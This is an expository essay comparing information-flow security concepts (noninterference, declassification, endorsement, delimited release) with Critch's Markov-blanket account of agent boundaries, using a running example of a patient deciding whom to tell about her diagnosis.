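# Declassification and Endorsement as Models of Permitted Crossings of an Agent's Boundary

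## Noninterference and why a person cannot satisfy it

Information flow control is the branch of computer security that studies where information goes after someone has gained access to it. Most everyday protection is access control. A password or a file permission determines who may open a medical record, but it does not limit what the program that opened the record does next, and that program may copy the contents into an email, through error or malice. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of three decades of research, gives this gap as a main reason for the field.

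The field's strictest rule is noninterference, under which secrets never affect what outsiders see and untrusted input never affects trusted results. Very few useful programs obey it, so researchers have developed two controlled ways to relax it. Declassification lets secret information out, and endorsement lets outside information count as reliable. People also keep some secrets and confide others, and resist some influences and learn from others, so the same vocabulary might describe the boundary around a person or any other agent. How well it does so depends on the exact definitions.

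### Labels and directions

A confidentiality label marks who may read a piece of data. The simplest scheme has two labels, secret and public, and information may move from public to secret but not from secret to public. For example, a hospital may copy a published drug price into a patient's file, but the file may not influence the published price list. An integrity label marks how far anyone may rely on the data, and the two labels trusted and untrusted are again enough. Trusted information may move into untrusted places, but untrusted information may not move into trusted ones. Anyone may quote the pharmacy's dosage table in an internet forum, but no forum post may alter the table.

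*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, by Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, combines confidentiality and integrity labels in a single ordering, in which secure flows run towards more confidentiality and less integrity. Public, trusted data can therefore go anywhere, while secret, untrusted data can go only to places that are just as secret and untrusted.

### The comparison of two runs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference as a relation between groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if its commands do not affect what the other group can see. For any sequence of commands *w*, *p(w)* is the sequence that remains after deleting every command that group *G* issued. Group *G* does not interfere with a user *u* if, for every possible *w*, *u* sees the same thing after *w* as after *p(w)*.

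For programs, researchers usually compare two runs instead. Call two states of a computer's memory public-equivalent if they agree on every public value, whatever their secret values. Leaving aside runs that never finish, a program *C* satisfies noninterference when, for all starting states *s* and *t*:

> if *s* and *t* are public-equivalent, then *C(s)* and *C(t)* are public-equivalent.

In other words, run the program twice, change only the secret, and check that the public results match. Suppose `diagnosis` and `record` are secret variables, and `day` and `notice` are public. This program passes:

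```
if day = 1 then record := diagnosis
           else notice := notice + 1
```

Whatever value `diagnosis` has, `day` and `notice` end up the same, because the secret goes only into another secret variable. The next program fails (`skip` means "do nothing"):

```
notice := 0;
if diagnosis = 1 then notice := 1 else skip
```

No line copies `diagnosis` into `notice`, yet the final value of `notice` is 1 for a patient with the illness and 0 for a patient without it. Sabelfeld and Myers call this an implicit flow because the information passes through the program's branching. When the patient is healthy, the program does nothing to `notice` after the first line, so a monitor that watches this run for forbidden assignments finds none, but a reader of `notice` still learns that the patient is healthy. This kind of leak can be detected only by comparing one run with another that could have happened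 instead.

The integrity version of noninterference replaces "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted". Two runs that differ only in untrusted inputs must end with the same trusted values. A program violates this if it sets a trusted `dose` to zero whenever an untrusted forum post recommends it. Treating integrity as the mirror image of secrecy goes back to MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force. The symmetry is imperfect because, as Sabelfeld and Myers point out, a system can damage its own integrity without outside contact by computing the wrong answer. Integrity noninterference does not prevent such errors.

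### Ana

A hospital clinic has sent a diagnosis to Ana alone, and her doctor, her employer and a close friend do not know it yet. She plans to tell her doctor everything, because treatment depends on it. She will tell her friend some of it, and her employer only that she will miss some Fridays. In the two-label scheme, her diagnosis is secret, and the other three are outsiders who see only what is public. Her settled beliefs about her health, and the decisions she bases on them, are trusted. Whatever anyone else tells her starts out untrusted.

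Applying noninterference to a person is only a small extension. Goguen and Meseguer intended their approach to cover partly or entirely manual systems. Biba's MITRE report illustrates threats to integrity with the human body, where an attacker with a knife is a direct external threat and poisoned food is an indirect one. He proposed keeping likely attackers away and not hiring them as cooks.

Noninterference compares two runs of Ana's life that differ only in whether she has the illness, and it requires that the doctor, the employer and the friend see the same behavior in both. She therefore cannot tell the doctor about the illness, and it cannot lead her to book an appointment, miss a Friday, or turn down a drink because of her tablets. Declining to talk about her health also reveals something if she declines only when she has something to hide, just as the second program leaks in the run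 where it does nothing. The diagnosis is allowed to affect only what she does in private, such as thinking about it or writing about it in a diary that nobody else reads.

How much of Ana's conduct the rule covers depends on what the others can notice. Sabelfeld and Myers list channels that carry information though nobody designed them to, including how long a program takes, whether it finishes, and how often each output appears over many runs. Ana's employer sees her working hours, while her friend sees her face and hears how long she takes to answer "How are you?" With discipline, she might follow the rule with her employer for a while, but following it with her friend would take a control over her expression that few people have.

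Caution makes the problem worse, because a system that marks as secret everything a secret may have influenced will, over time, mark nearly everything. This effect is called label creep, and Sabelfeld and Myers judge that it makes labelling during a run too restrictive to be generally useful. A serious diagnosis affects most of what a person later thinks and plans, so if Ana followed this rule, she would soon have little left that she could talk about.

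The integrity half restricts influence in the other direction, from others to Ana. Suppose the doctor, who somehow knows about the illness, recommends surgery in one run and waiting in the other. Ana's trusted decisions must be the same in both, so the advice cannot affect what she does. She may listen and remember the words as hearsay, provided nothing she relies on depends on them. Biba's strict policy goes further and forbids a subject (his word for an active part of a system) even to observe a source less trusted than itself, so Ana could not listen to the doctor at all.

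Biba considered two milder policies. Under the first, a subject may read anything, but its integrity level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read and never rises again. Biba conceded that this "has rather disagreeable behavior", since the only way to recover is to start the subject afresh. Ana's level would fall to that of the least reliable rumour she had ever heard. Under the second, a subject may read anything and keep its level, but is responsible for checking what it reads. This is closer to how sensible adults live, but it gives up most of the guarantee, because it only blocks direct tampering and leaves Ana to judge bad advice for herself.

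Someone who obeys both halves of noninterference towards everyone is what Goguen and Meseguer call isolated, meaning that nothing flows out or in. Isolation is a sensible aim for separate compartments of an operating system, but for a person it is worse than solitary confinement, where the guard still notices that the prisoner is ill.

This result comes partly from using only two labels. Military schemes add compartments for different subject areas, and one could put Ana and her doctor in a compartment called "health", with the doctor at least as trusted there as Ana is. The diagnosis could then reach the doctor, and the advice could reach Ana, without breaking the rule. This works for standing relationships, but the rule no longer protects Ana from the doctor inside the compartment, and the doctor may never let the diagnosis show to anyone outside it, even on a bill to an insurer.

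The repair does not help with the friend. On Monday the friend has no clearance. On Tuesday evening Ana decides to talk, and the friend learns one more thing about her, but not everything in the compartment. She changed the label on one piece of information, and a scheme of fixed labels does not allow this. Ordinary software has the same problem. Sabelfeld and Sands observe in *Declassification* that noninterference rejects programs that publish an average salary, sell information or check a password, since each must reveal something about a secret to be useful.

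### Downgrades, and the claim to be tested

Declassification is the deliberate relabelling of secret information so that more parties may read it. Ana declassifies part of her diagnosis when she tells her friend the name of the illness. Endorsement is the deliberate relabelling of untrusted information as trusted. Ana endorses her doctor's advice when she begins to rely on it. Either act is called a downgrade because it lowers the restriction on where the information may flow, even though endorsement raises the information's standing.

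"Once downgrading is permitted, noninterference is lost", Cecchetti and colleagues write, and they ask whether any meaningful guarantee can take its place. After Tuesday evening, the Ana with the illness and the Ana without it look different to the friend, as they should. Comparing the two runs reveals a difference, but not whether it is the one Ana intended or whether the friend also found the clinic's letter on the table.

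One response is to exempt each welcome flow from noninterference, with no condition on its content, place, time or author. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy of roughly this kind, which they call naive release. It counts a program as secure if, for any two of its runs, either both look the same to the public or at least one executes a declassification. Once Ana has told her friend that she has a headache, the policy allows anything else to leak in the same run, even to her employer. Goguen and Meseguer had already criticized "trusted processes" in 1982, meaning parts of a system that are allowed to violate its security policy. They thought it needlessly dangerous to let such parts act arbitrarily, and they wanted precise policies for how those parts interact with the rest of the system. Their own policies could include declassification from the start.

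The alternative is the authorised downgrade, which a stated policy permits and an entitled party carries out. This report tests the claim that the flows a person welcomes, such as confiding in a friend or learning from a teacher, are authorised downgrades and not exceptions. If the claim holds, a person's boundary consists partly of rules for crossing it, and Ana respects hers as fully by talking on Tuesday as she did by keeping quiet on Monday. The crossings that break the rules would include what the researcher Andrew Critch calls infiltration and exfiltration, in which influence enters a living system without going through its perceptions or leaves it without going through its actions.

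Evidence for the claim would have to come from policies that allow a welcome flow and block similar unwelcome ones. A rule that lets Ana choose to tell her friend the name of the illness should permit Tuesday's conversation. It should not permit the friend to read the same words in Ana's private messages, or to draw out the test results as well with a clever question. It should also preserve some form of the two-run guarantee, so that the friend cannot distinguish two versions of Ana who differ only in what she has withheld. Sabelfeld and Sands add the requirement of conservativity, meaning that where there are no declassifications, the policy must be equivalent to noninterference. This is a weak requirement, since naive release meets it.

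Some welcome flows are never authorised, and these would count against the claim. A friend notices that Ana looks tired and brings soup, and Ana is glad even though she released nothing. A child learns a language from its parents before it has any policy about whom to believe. A good argument may change Ana's standards of evidence, including the one she would have used to decide whether to listen to it. If most of what people value in one another's company is like this, the model fits little beyond explicit consent, such as a signed form.

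The claim could also fail by becoming too easy to satisfy. After any conversation, one can write a policy that permits exactly what passed in it and call the flow authorised, but such a policy is really an exception. The claim has content only if Ana could have stated the policy beforehand and some conversations would have violated it.

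## Boundary crossings in the Markov-blanket account

Declassification and endorsement both start from a general ban and then permit particular flows. A narrower ban could let most everyday flows through without permission. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defines the boundary of a living system in this way. He wants AI systems to respect the boundaries of people and of humanity as a whole, but he defines boundaries only in terms of information and causes, so his definitions also apply to Ana and her friend.

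### Viscera, boundary and environment

Critch represents the whole world, in full detail, as a state that changes in steps. Each state depends only on the one before it, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. He divides every state into four parts:

- The viscera (*V*) are the interior of the living system. Ana's include her organs, thoughts and memories.
- The active boundary (*A*) consists of the features that the viscera mainly control, such as her speech and movements.
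- The passive boundary (*P*) consists of the features that the environment mainly controls, such as the state of her eyes and ears.
- The environment (*E*) is everything else, including her doctor and her friend.

Together these must account for everything in the world without counting anything twice, but they need not be separate regions of space.

Some features of a boundary are hard to assign to one side. Scott Garrabrant, who works on mathematical models of agents, objected in a comment on Critch's post that both sides, or neither, may seem to control a given part of the boundary. Critch suggested calculating each side's share of control with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. By that method, a blush would probably count as one of Ana's actions, though she cannot help it.

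A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets. Someone who knows the blanket's values learns nothing more about one side by observing the other. Critch calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because influence leaves through *A* and enters through *P*, and approximate because real boundaries leak. As examples of leaks, Chris Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, gives airborne viruses, which people cannot fully keep out, and brain waves, which spread beyond the head.

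### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information. *I*(*X* ; *Y* | *Z*) is the average number of bits that learning *Y* gives about *X* to someone who already knows *Z*. With a prime for the next time step, his definitions are:

> Infiltration = Agg *I*( *V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P* )
>
> Exfiltration = Agg *I*( *P*′, *E*′ ; *V* | *A*, *P*, *E* )

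Infiltration is the information that the present environment gives about Ana's next inner state and actions, beyond what her present inner state, actions and perceptions already give. Exfiltration is the information that her present inner state gives about the next environment and her next perceptions, beyond what the present environment, her perceptions and her actions already give. "Agg" combines the values for all time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum. The choice matters because a single stabbing barely changes the average over a long life but may set the maximum.

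To illustrate the first formula, suppose that *V*, *A*, *P* and *E* are each 0 or 1, that Ana's action never changes, and that *E* is a fair coin toss independent of the other three.

- If her next inner state copies her perception (*V*′ = *P*), anyone who knows *P* already knows *V*′. Learning *E* adds nothing, so infiltration is 0 bits.
- If her next inner state copies the environment directly (*V*′ = *E*), someone who knows only *V*, *A* and *P* can do no better than guess. Learning *E* settles the matter, so infiltration is 1 bit.
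- If her next inner state copies the environment correctly nine times in ten, infiltration is about 0.53 bits.

Exfiltration works the same way in reverse. It is 0 bits if the environment copies Ana's action and 1 bit if the environment copies an inner state that can't be guessed from the rest.

The formulas count only information that the proper channel lacked, so they do not detect a second route that carries the same information as that channel. If Ana's perception always matched the environment exactly, a direct copy of the environment would score 0 bits, because her perception would already have revealed it.

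### Speech and perception

Suppose the doctor tells Ana to take her tablets with food. The sound is in the room at one step and in her ears at the next, and she knows the advice one step later. Her thoughts depend on what was in her ears one step earlier, so infiltration is 0 bits. It stays at 0 even if a year of the doctor's advice changes her whole way of life. In the other direction, Ana decides to tell her friend the name of the illness, says it, and the friend hears it. The friend's new knowledge depends on what Ana said, so exfiltration is also 0 bits.

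Noninterference forbids both conversations, but a ban on exfiltration requires only that the friend be unable to tell the ill Ana from the healthy Ana when the two say and do the same things. If they act differently, the friend may learn whatever their actions reveal.

*Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022) uses "privacy" for keeping information inside the boundary and "free will" for keeping outside features from controlling the inside. These match the confidentiality and integrity halves of noninterference, except that Critch's version of each allows some crossings by design.

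Critch's measure of exfiltration distinguishes spying from conversation, but it does not limit what a conversation releases. A friend who reads the name of the illness in Ana's private messages, before she has told anyone, learns something that her actions did not reveal. If the messages count as part of her viscera, this is exfiltration. A friend who draws out her test results with a clever question gets them from her own words, so exfiltration stays at 0 bits. It also stays at 0 bits when Ana's tired face prompts a friend to bring soup. Her body controls her face, so her tiredness leaves through the active boundary, although she did not choose to reveal it.

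These results also assume short time steps. If a sound in the room could become a thought within one step, the environment at one step would directly predict Ana's thoughts at the next, and hearing would count as infiltration. Critch leaves the length of a step open and does not think it crucial. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, calls the single global clock "clearly inadequate" in Lakin and davidad's written dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024). He prefers a model that records only which events causally precede which others.

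### Four crossings

Welcome and unwelcome influences can each reach Ana through her senses or around them.

| Case | Does Ana welcome it? | Route | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her doctor teaches her about the illness | Yes | Through her perceptions | 0 bits |
| A salesman lies to her about a cure | No | Through her perceptions | 0 bits |
| A surgeon operates with her consent | Yes | Around her perceptions | Above 0 |
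| A stranger stabs her | No | Around her perceptions | Above 0 |

Ana may enjoy listening to the salesman because she does not know he is lying, but his influence is unwelcome in the sense that she would reject it if she knew. The surgeon's scalpel and the stranger's knife both belong to the environment, even inside her body, where they change her tissue directly. Infiltration distinguishes these cases only by channel, so it does not show which of them Ana welcomes.

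The score also does not measure harm, because mutual information reflects only what varies. An attack would score 0 bits if Ana's inner state and perceptions already made every detail of it certain, since the environment would add no information. The score therefore depends on which histories of the world the calculation includes and how probable each one is. If the calculation includes only peaceful histories, Ana's boundary may look perfect even though nothing has tested it.

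The account deliberately omits preferences. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, calls it a misunderstanding to treat boundaries as "just preferences", and quotes Critch's aim of making boundaries more fundamental than preferences. Critch argues that information and causation mean much the same to everyone, whereas preferences are idiosyncratic. Different parties could then agree on where a boundary lies without first agreeing on what its owner should want. He also conjectures that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting boundaries, though he labels this speculation.

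A comment on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* describes a case that makes this hard to maintain. A cell generally lets viruses in, as it does nutrients, so they do not have to break through its membrane. The commenter could not distinguish infection from feeding without referring to the cell's preferences. Ana lets in a lie in roughly the same way that the cell lets in a virus.

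### The decision-rule test

Critch does have a way to tell some welcome crossings from unwelcome ones. The last part of his definition of a living system is that it makes decisions which keep it going as the kind of system it is. He models these with a decision rule, a function from the present viscera, actions and perceptions to probabilities for the next viscera and actions:

> *r* : ( *V*, *A*, *P* ) → probabilities for ( *V*′, *A*′ )

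The rule's inputs do not include the environment, so it can predict the system perfectly only when infiltration is zero. Any direct influence from outside would make some predictions wrong. Critch stresses that a rule with little error accurately describes what the system does, but that this implies nothing about whether the system decides well.

His example is two paramecia (single-celled organisms) called Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its boundary to exchange DNA. If Alex does this in a way that lets Bailey's rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open too, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Whether a crossing violates a boundary depends on whether it follows the other party's decision rule.

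The surgeon passes this test because Ana's rule led her to sign the consent form, and the stranger fails it because no decision of Ana's led to the stabbing. But it is less clear what "in accordance with" requires once a boundary is open. Bailey's rule can predict that Bailey will open, but not which genes will arrive, because those come from Alex and the environment is not among the rule's inputs. While the exchange lasts, infiltration may be well above zero and the rule describes Bailey imperfectly. The test therefore seems to apply only to the decision to open, not to what happens next. A surgeon who removes a healthy kidney along with the tumour would seem to pass too, because Ana chose to let the surgeon in.

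Anaesthesia adds a difficulty because Alex must let Bailey's rule keep operating, but an unconscious patient makes no decisions. Her consent has to carry over from an earlier time, and the test doesn't specify how long a decision lasts or how she could withdraw it.

Consented surgery is davidad's standard example of what plain boundaries cannot handle. In the dialogue with Lakin, he points out that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the scalpel, and the patient could do nothing about it. He thinks Critch's fuller idea of "boundary protocols" would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries if it worked, but in February 2024 he did not see how to fill in its mathematical details.

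The lie also passes Critch's test, and this is a more serious problem than the surgery. Given what Ana has heard, her own rule leads her to believe the salesman. A threat passes too, because a robber's demand for her purse reaches her through her ears, and her rule, which includes a strong tendency to stay alive, leads her to hand it over. The rule describes how she responds to any perceptions, including those someone else arranged to get that response. To exclude the lie and the threat, the test would need a further condition on how her perceptions came about.

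### Piercing, violating and dissolving

In a comment on Lakin's post about safety, davidad defines a forbidden crossing differently and calls it piercing. His definition compares two models of a person that divide the world into the same parts. The first model lets influence pass only through perceptions and actions, and the second lets it pass anywhere. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse, relative to the second's, than they would have been without that action.

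This is close to Critch's measure. If both models are as accurate as possible and their errors are measured in bits, the difference between their errors in predicting Ana's next inner state and actions equals infiltration at that step. The main additions are the comparison with what would otherwise have happened and a simplified model of typical human life in place of a full description of the world.

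These additions let davidad judge some cases another commenter proposed. Distracting someone by speaking probably does not pierce a boundary, unless the sound does damage or lies far outside what the senses normally handle. Destroying a person's food sources almost surely does not, and withholding a cure definitely does not, because an omission adds no error. Enclosing someone's house in concrete probably does. Although nothing has entered the person, the model predicts that they can walk to the next street, as a typical human can, and that prediction is now wrong. If the person was already a prisoner, more concrete would make no difference.

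Advertising is a harder case for this account. An advertisement does not pierce the boundary if the model of typical human interaction already predicts its effect on people's decisions. Only an unprecedented stimulus would, so any manipulation common enough to be typical is allowed. davidad concedes that the familiar patterns of advertising are "already pretty bad", calls this a weak point, and wants additional criteria for psychological harm. He also thinks that protecting people requires positive goals, such as clean water, which no rule about boundaries provides.

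A more sceptical commenter on the same post doubts that any precise definition of a membrane could be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety. A narrow definition leaves ways to hurt someone without piercing the membrane. Another participant's example is harming people the victim cares about and making sure the victim never finds out. A definition wide enough to cover a person's entire state would forbid nearly all contact, so people would have to rely on implied consent and the membrane would serve no purpose. One reply correctly objects that nobody has proved this for every possible definition, but the dilemma does apply to the definitions considered so far.

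Crossings also differ in whether the boundary survives them. Lakin describes membranes as maintaining themselves despite disturbance, and a violation need not end that ability. Someone who injects Ana with harmless saline against her will violates her boundary, but she can still refuse an injection the next day. Someone who injects her with a deadly poison dissolves the boundary, because nobody remains to maintain it. In Critch's terms, the same decision rule still describes the system after the saline, but not after the poison. Repetition can blur this difference, since forced injections several times a day would leave Ana with little control over her body even if each one were harmless.

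This distinction ranks crossings by severity, not by whether they are welcome. A commenter on the davidad dialogue asks whether euthanasia is always a violation. If the patient chose it, her own decision rule led her boundary to dissolve, which Critch's test seems to permit. But his definition of a living system assumes a decision rule that perpetuates itself.

### Where the boundary lies

All these measures assume that someone has already located the boundary. Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, argued that a Markov blanket cannot locate it, and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. Demski represents the world as a network of variables, which might be the physical properties of small regions of space at particular times. A blanket is a fixed set of these variables.

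A fixed set of variables works for an agent that stays still or moves predictably. But on Friday Ana will be either at the clinic or at work, depending on how she feels. A set that covers both places includes one where she isn't, and a set that covers only one may miss her. Learning where she went does not help, because a blanket is a property of the model, fixed before anyone learns the values of its variables. One could build the network with a variable that stands for Ana wherever she goes, but whoever built it would already have identified her and would not need a blanket to find her.

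John Wentworth, another researcher in the same circle, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow, because a blanket can be any variable that leaves the two sides independent given its value, not only a set of places in a network. Demski suggested, as an example, the temperature and lighting at the surface of the skin, which are well defined wherever the skin is. He accepted Wentworth's point, noted that his own argument had made an unnecessary assumption, and added "Unless they're non-causal" to the post's title.

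The withdrawal was only partial, since Wentworth thought the argument still showed that the simplest setup lacks an account of where the agent is. Demski answered that a blanket made from such variables may lose its connection with cause and effect, which Critch needs to distinguish inputs from outputs. Another commenter proposed a repair that uses a high-level causal model with variables such as "Ana's skin", where every intervention on the physical details corresponds to an intervention on the high-level model. If no such model exists, the account loses its basis for distinguishing influences that went through Ana's perceptions from those that went around them.

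Critch's formulas can follow a moving agent because he defines the four parts as functions of the whole state of the world, not as fixed places, but someone must still choose the functions. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) criticise a related literature, inspired by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, for confusing Markov blankets as a tool of inference with physical borders between an agent and its environment. Critch rejects Friston's premise that organisms minimise surprise, but the warning applies to him as well. In his reply to Garrabrant, he widens the choice of functions further because he wants "boundary" to cover social boundaries, which are often hard to express in terms of particles.

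If the clinic's letter on Ana's table counts as part of her viscera, a friend who reads it has obtained information that did not pass through her actions. If the letter counts as part of the environment, the friend has only looked at the room, and exfiltration is 0 bits.

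## What is released: limits on the content of a disclosure

Critch's measure of exfiltration does not limit what Ana gives away in conversation. Such a limit has to refer to content, as several kinds of declassification policy do.

Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies along four dimensions. "What" policies limit the part of a secret that may come out, and "who" policies limit the parties that control its release. "Where" policies confine releases to certain points in a program or certain routes between labels, and "when" policies limit when releases may happen, for example only after a payment arrives. Ana might decide that her friend may learn the name of the illness but not the test results (what), that only she may disclose it (who), only in conversation (where), and not before she has told her parents (when). A policy on one dimension leaves the others open to laundering,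 the use of a permitted release to extract information it was not meant to release. For this reason, Askarov and Sabelfeld argue in *Localized Delimited Release* for combining defences along the different dimensions.

### Secrets that look alike

A "what" policy needs a way to describe partial knowledge. Sabelfeld and Sands use an equivalence relation, an idea that E. S. Cohen brought into security research in the 1970s. It sorts all possible values of a secret into groups, and an observer cannot tell apart two values in the same group. Suppose the secret is a whole number and the policy permits the release of its parity, meaning whether it is even or odd. There are then two groups, and for any numbers *m* and *n*:

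> *m* Parity *n* exactly when *m* mod 2 = *n* mod 2

For someone who knows nothing about the secret, all numbers form a single group. Learning more splits this group into smaller ones, until each number is a group of its own once they know the secret completely.

The policy becomes a test for programs. Let *s*(*m*) be the public result when the secret is *m* and the public inputs stay fixed. The program releases no more than the parity if, for all *m* and *n*:

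> if *m* Parity *n*, then *s*(*m*) = *s*(*n*)

In effect, the test assumes that the observer already knows the parity and checks that the program reveals nothing more. A program that publishes the remainder after division by 4 fails, since 1 and 3 are both odd but give different results. A program that publishes nothing passes, because the policy limits what may be released but does not require any release. If all numbers form one group, the test is ordinary noninterference.

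The same test applies to Ana, whose employer wants a note on whether she can work nights. The employer knows that her clinic treats eight illnesses, A to H, and that only G and H rule out night work. The note may reveal only whether she is "fit" or "unfit", so the policy puts the illnesses in two groups, A to F and G to H. Ana has G. Her note passes the test if it would have been identical had she had H instead. If the clinic's paper shows the department's name, and different departments treat G and H, the note fails even though the doctor wrote only "unfit".

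This policy permits a welcome disclosure and rules out a very similar one, as the claim about authorised downgrades requires.

Other researchers describe the same knowledge as a shrinking set. Askarov and Sabelfeld, in their work on a policy called gradual release, model an attacker's knowledge as the set of secret inputs that are still possible. Naumann (2026), in *Assuming You Knew*, uses such sets to state a condition for every step of a run. Leaving aside what an observer learns from the mere fact that the program keeps going, the condition is:

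> possible after the step ⊇ possible before the step ∩ permitted by the policy

The last set contains every input that agrees with the real one on everything the policy releases. Before reading the note, the employer considers all eight illnesses possible. The policy permits the employer to narrow them to G and H, but no further. If the note is on the clinic's headed paper, only G remains possible, so the employer has learned more than the policy permits.

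### The sick note in bits

Counting bits gives a rougher limit, on how much comes out and not on which part. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities into two equally likely halves. If the employer considers the eight illnesses equally likely, Ana's diagnosis carries 3 bits, because three such answers would identify it. The note releases less:

| Note | Chance | Illnesses still possible | Bits released | Bits left |
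|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fit" | 6 in 8 | 6 | 0.42 | 2.58 |
| "Unfit" | 2 in 8 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | | | 0.81 | 2.19 |

The average covers all the patients who might need a note. For Ana, who has G, the note releases 2 bits, and the employer now has an even chance of guessing her illness.

A limit on the average number of bits released can also permit two very different notes. Suppose the limit is 1.1 bits. One permitted note reveals only whether the illness is among A to D or among E to H. It releases exactly 1 bit and raises an employer's chance of guessing the illness from 12.5% to 25%. Another names the illness if it is G or H and otherwise reads "fit". It releases about 1.06 bits on average, but it raises the chance of a correct guess to 37.5% and fully reveals the illness of patients with G or H.

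Sabelfeld and Sands treat "how much" as an abstraction of "what", but the amount leaves out something Ana cares about. If two of the eight illnesses are psychiatric, a note that reveals only whether she has one of those two also releases 0.81 bits, yet she may mind it far more than a note about night work. Li and Zdancewic (2005), in *Downgrading Policies and Relaxed Noninterference*, object that comparing quantities of leakage often has no directly sensible meaning. Bits are still useful for adding up several releases, but Ana needs to know the groups of illnesses to decide which releases to make.

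### Escape hatches

Listing groups by hand is awkward for a programmer. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, let the programmer mark expressions in the program itself as releasable, such as `declassify(parity(h))`. They call these expressions escape hatches. A program *C* satisfies delimited release when, for all starting states *s* and *t*:

If *s* and *t* are public-equivalent, and every escape hatch has the same value in both, then *C(s)* and *C(t)* are public-equivalent.

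This is noninterference with one extra condition, so a program without escape hatches must satisfy ordinary noninterference. Each hatch also sorts secrets into groups, with two secrets in the same group when the marked expression has the same value for both. For the sick note, the hatch would be `declassify(unfit(diagnosis))`. Because the definition collects hatches from the whole program, even a hatch in code that never runs counts as permission.

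A hatch can make a release conditional by combining secret and public values. If the illnesses are numbered from 1 to 8, and `signed` is 1 when a colleague has signed a confidentiality agreement and 0 otherwise, `declassify(diagnosis * signed)` releases the diagnosis only to a colleague who has signed.

Because the hatches refer to values at the start of the run, they block a kind of attack that Sabelfeld and Myers illustrate with an electronic wallet. A shop may learn whether the secret balance covers the price of an item. If it does, the program subtracts the price from the balance and adds it to a public record of spending. A dishonest program can choose prices that reveal the balance. With a balance of 5, it tries a price of 4, succeeds and leaves 1. It then tries 2 and fails, and tries 1 and succeeds. The public record shows 4 + 1 = 5, which is the whole balance. Each comparison looks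 like the permitted one, but delimited release permits only a comparison of the original balance with the original price, so it rejects the program. Similarly, Ana may let a friend ask whether her blood count is below normal. If the friend then asks about one threshold after another, the answers go beyond what she agreed to.

Delimited release cannot express every limit of this sort. It treats all the marked expressions as released, so a programmer cannot use it to release either of two secrets but not both. Ana could not use it to let her friend choose between hearing the name of the illness and hearing the test results. Sabelfeld and Myers suggest adding "either-or" policies.

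### Policies written as functions

Li and Zdancewic attach the policy to the secret instead of the program. Each secret carries one or more functions, and the result of applying any of them to the secret is public. A function that always returns the same constant reveals nothing about the secret, while one that returns its input unchanged makes the secret public. Their guarantee, relaxed noninterference, is that a program can be rewritten under a fixed set of rules so that it contains no secrets and receives only the results of the permitted functions.

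For a password, the permitted function compares it with a public guess and returns "equal" or "not equal". A login page must reveal at least this much, but repeated comparisons can reveal the whole password. A program can try 0, then 1, then 2, and stop at the first match. Li and Zdancewic accept this program as secure because the search takes time exponential in the length of the password.

Groups of secrets cannot express that defence. For any two passwords, some guess tells them apart, so each password forms its own group. As Sabelfeld and Sands point out, under this model the comparison policy is equivalent to publishing the password. Li and Zdancewic preserve the difference by restricting their rewriting rules. If the rules allowed replacing any program with another that always gives the same result, they would allow replacing the password with the search that finds it, and so publishing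 it at once. Sabelfeld and Sands reply that the approach has no clear basis for choosing one set of rules over another, and that the chosen rules do not preserve running time.

Releasing information slowly protects Ana much less than it protects a password. Eight random lower-case letters allow about 209 billion passwords, but a colleague who may ask "Is it A?", "Is it B?" and so on needs at most seven honest answers to identify one of eight illnesses. Limiting the number of questions may not help either. Naumann describes a password policy that allows about ten guesses, but warns that even this is unacceptable if there are too few possible passwords.

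Li and Zdancewic state that their guarantee does not cover whether a policy is wise. It reduces what people must check, since policies are usually several orders of magnitude shorter than programs. Later work kept this approach and changed how programmers write the policies. *Type-based Declassification for Free* (2019) assigns a releasing function to each secret that may be disclosed and forbids the release of any other. *Polymorphic Relaxed Noninterference* (2019) builds policies from object interfaces, which programmers already use to limit what other code can do with a value.

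### Facts that give away the secret

Any "what" policy based on groups may permit more than its author intends. If the hatch is *f*(*h*) and *f* is invertible, two secrets give the same result only if they are equal, so permission to release *f*(*h*) is permission to release *h*. Sabelfeld and Sands give a program that declassifies *f*(*h*) and then publishes *h* directly, and delimited release accepts it.

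The result is right if *f* adds 1 to a number, since anyone can subtract it again, but wrong if *f* is encryption. A programmer who marks the encrypted diagnosis as releasable does not mean to publish the diagnosis, but the definition does not depend on how hard a function is to undo.

Ana might decide to let people know which tablets she takes but not why. If each of the eight illnesses has its own drug, naming the drug identifies the illness, so she has permitted the release of her diagnosis. If her drug treats three of the illnesses, three remain possible. Her rule might protect her diagnosis well enough from a single listener who knows no pharmacology. But the more people she tells, the more likely it is that one of them is a nurse, who can work out the diagnosis and tell others. Someone who discloses a little to many people should therefore make the pessimistic assumption and judge each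 fact by what the best-informed listener could infer from it.

### Small releases that add up

A shop may keep up to four digits of a customer's card number for its records. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that such a policy does not specify who chooses the digits. An attacker who can ask for different digits at each purchase can obtain all sixteen in four purchases without violating the policy. "Who" policies govern control over the choice, but permitted disclosures can add up to the full number even without an attacker.

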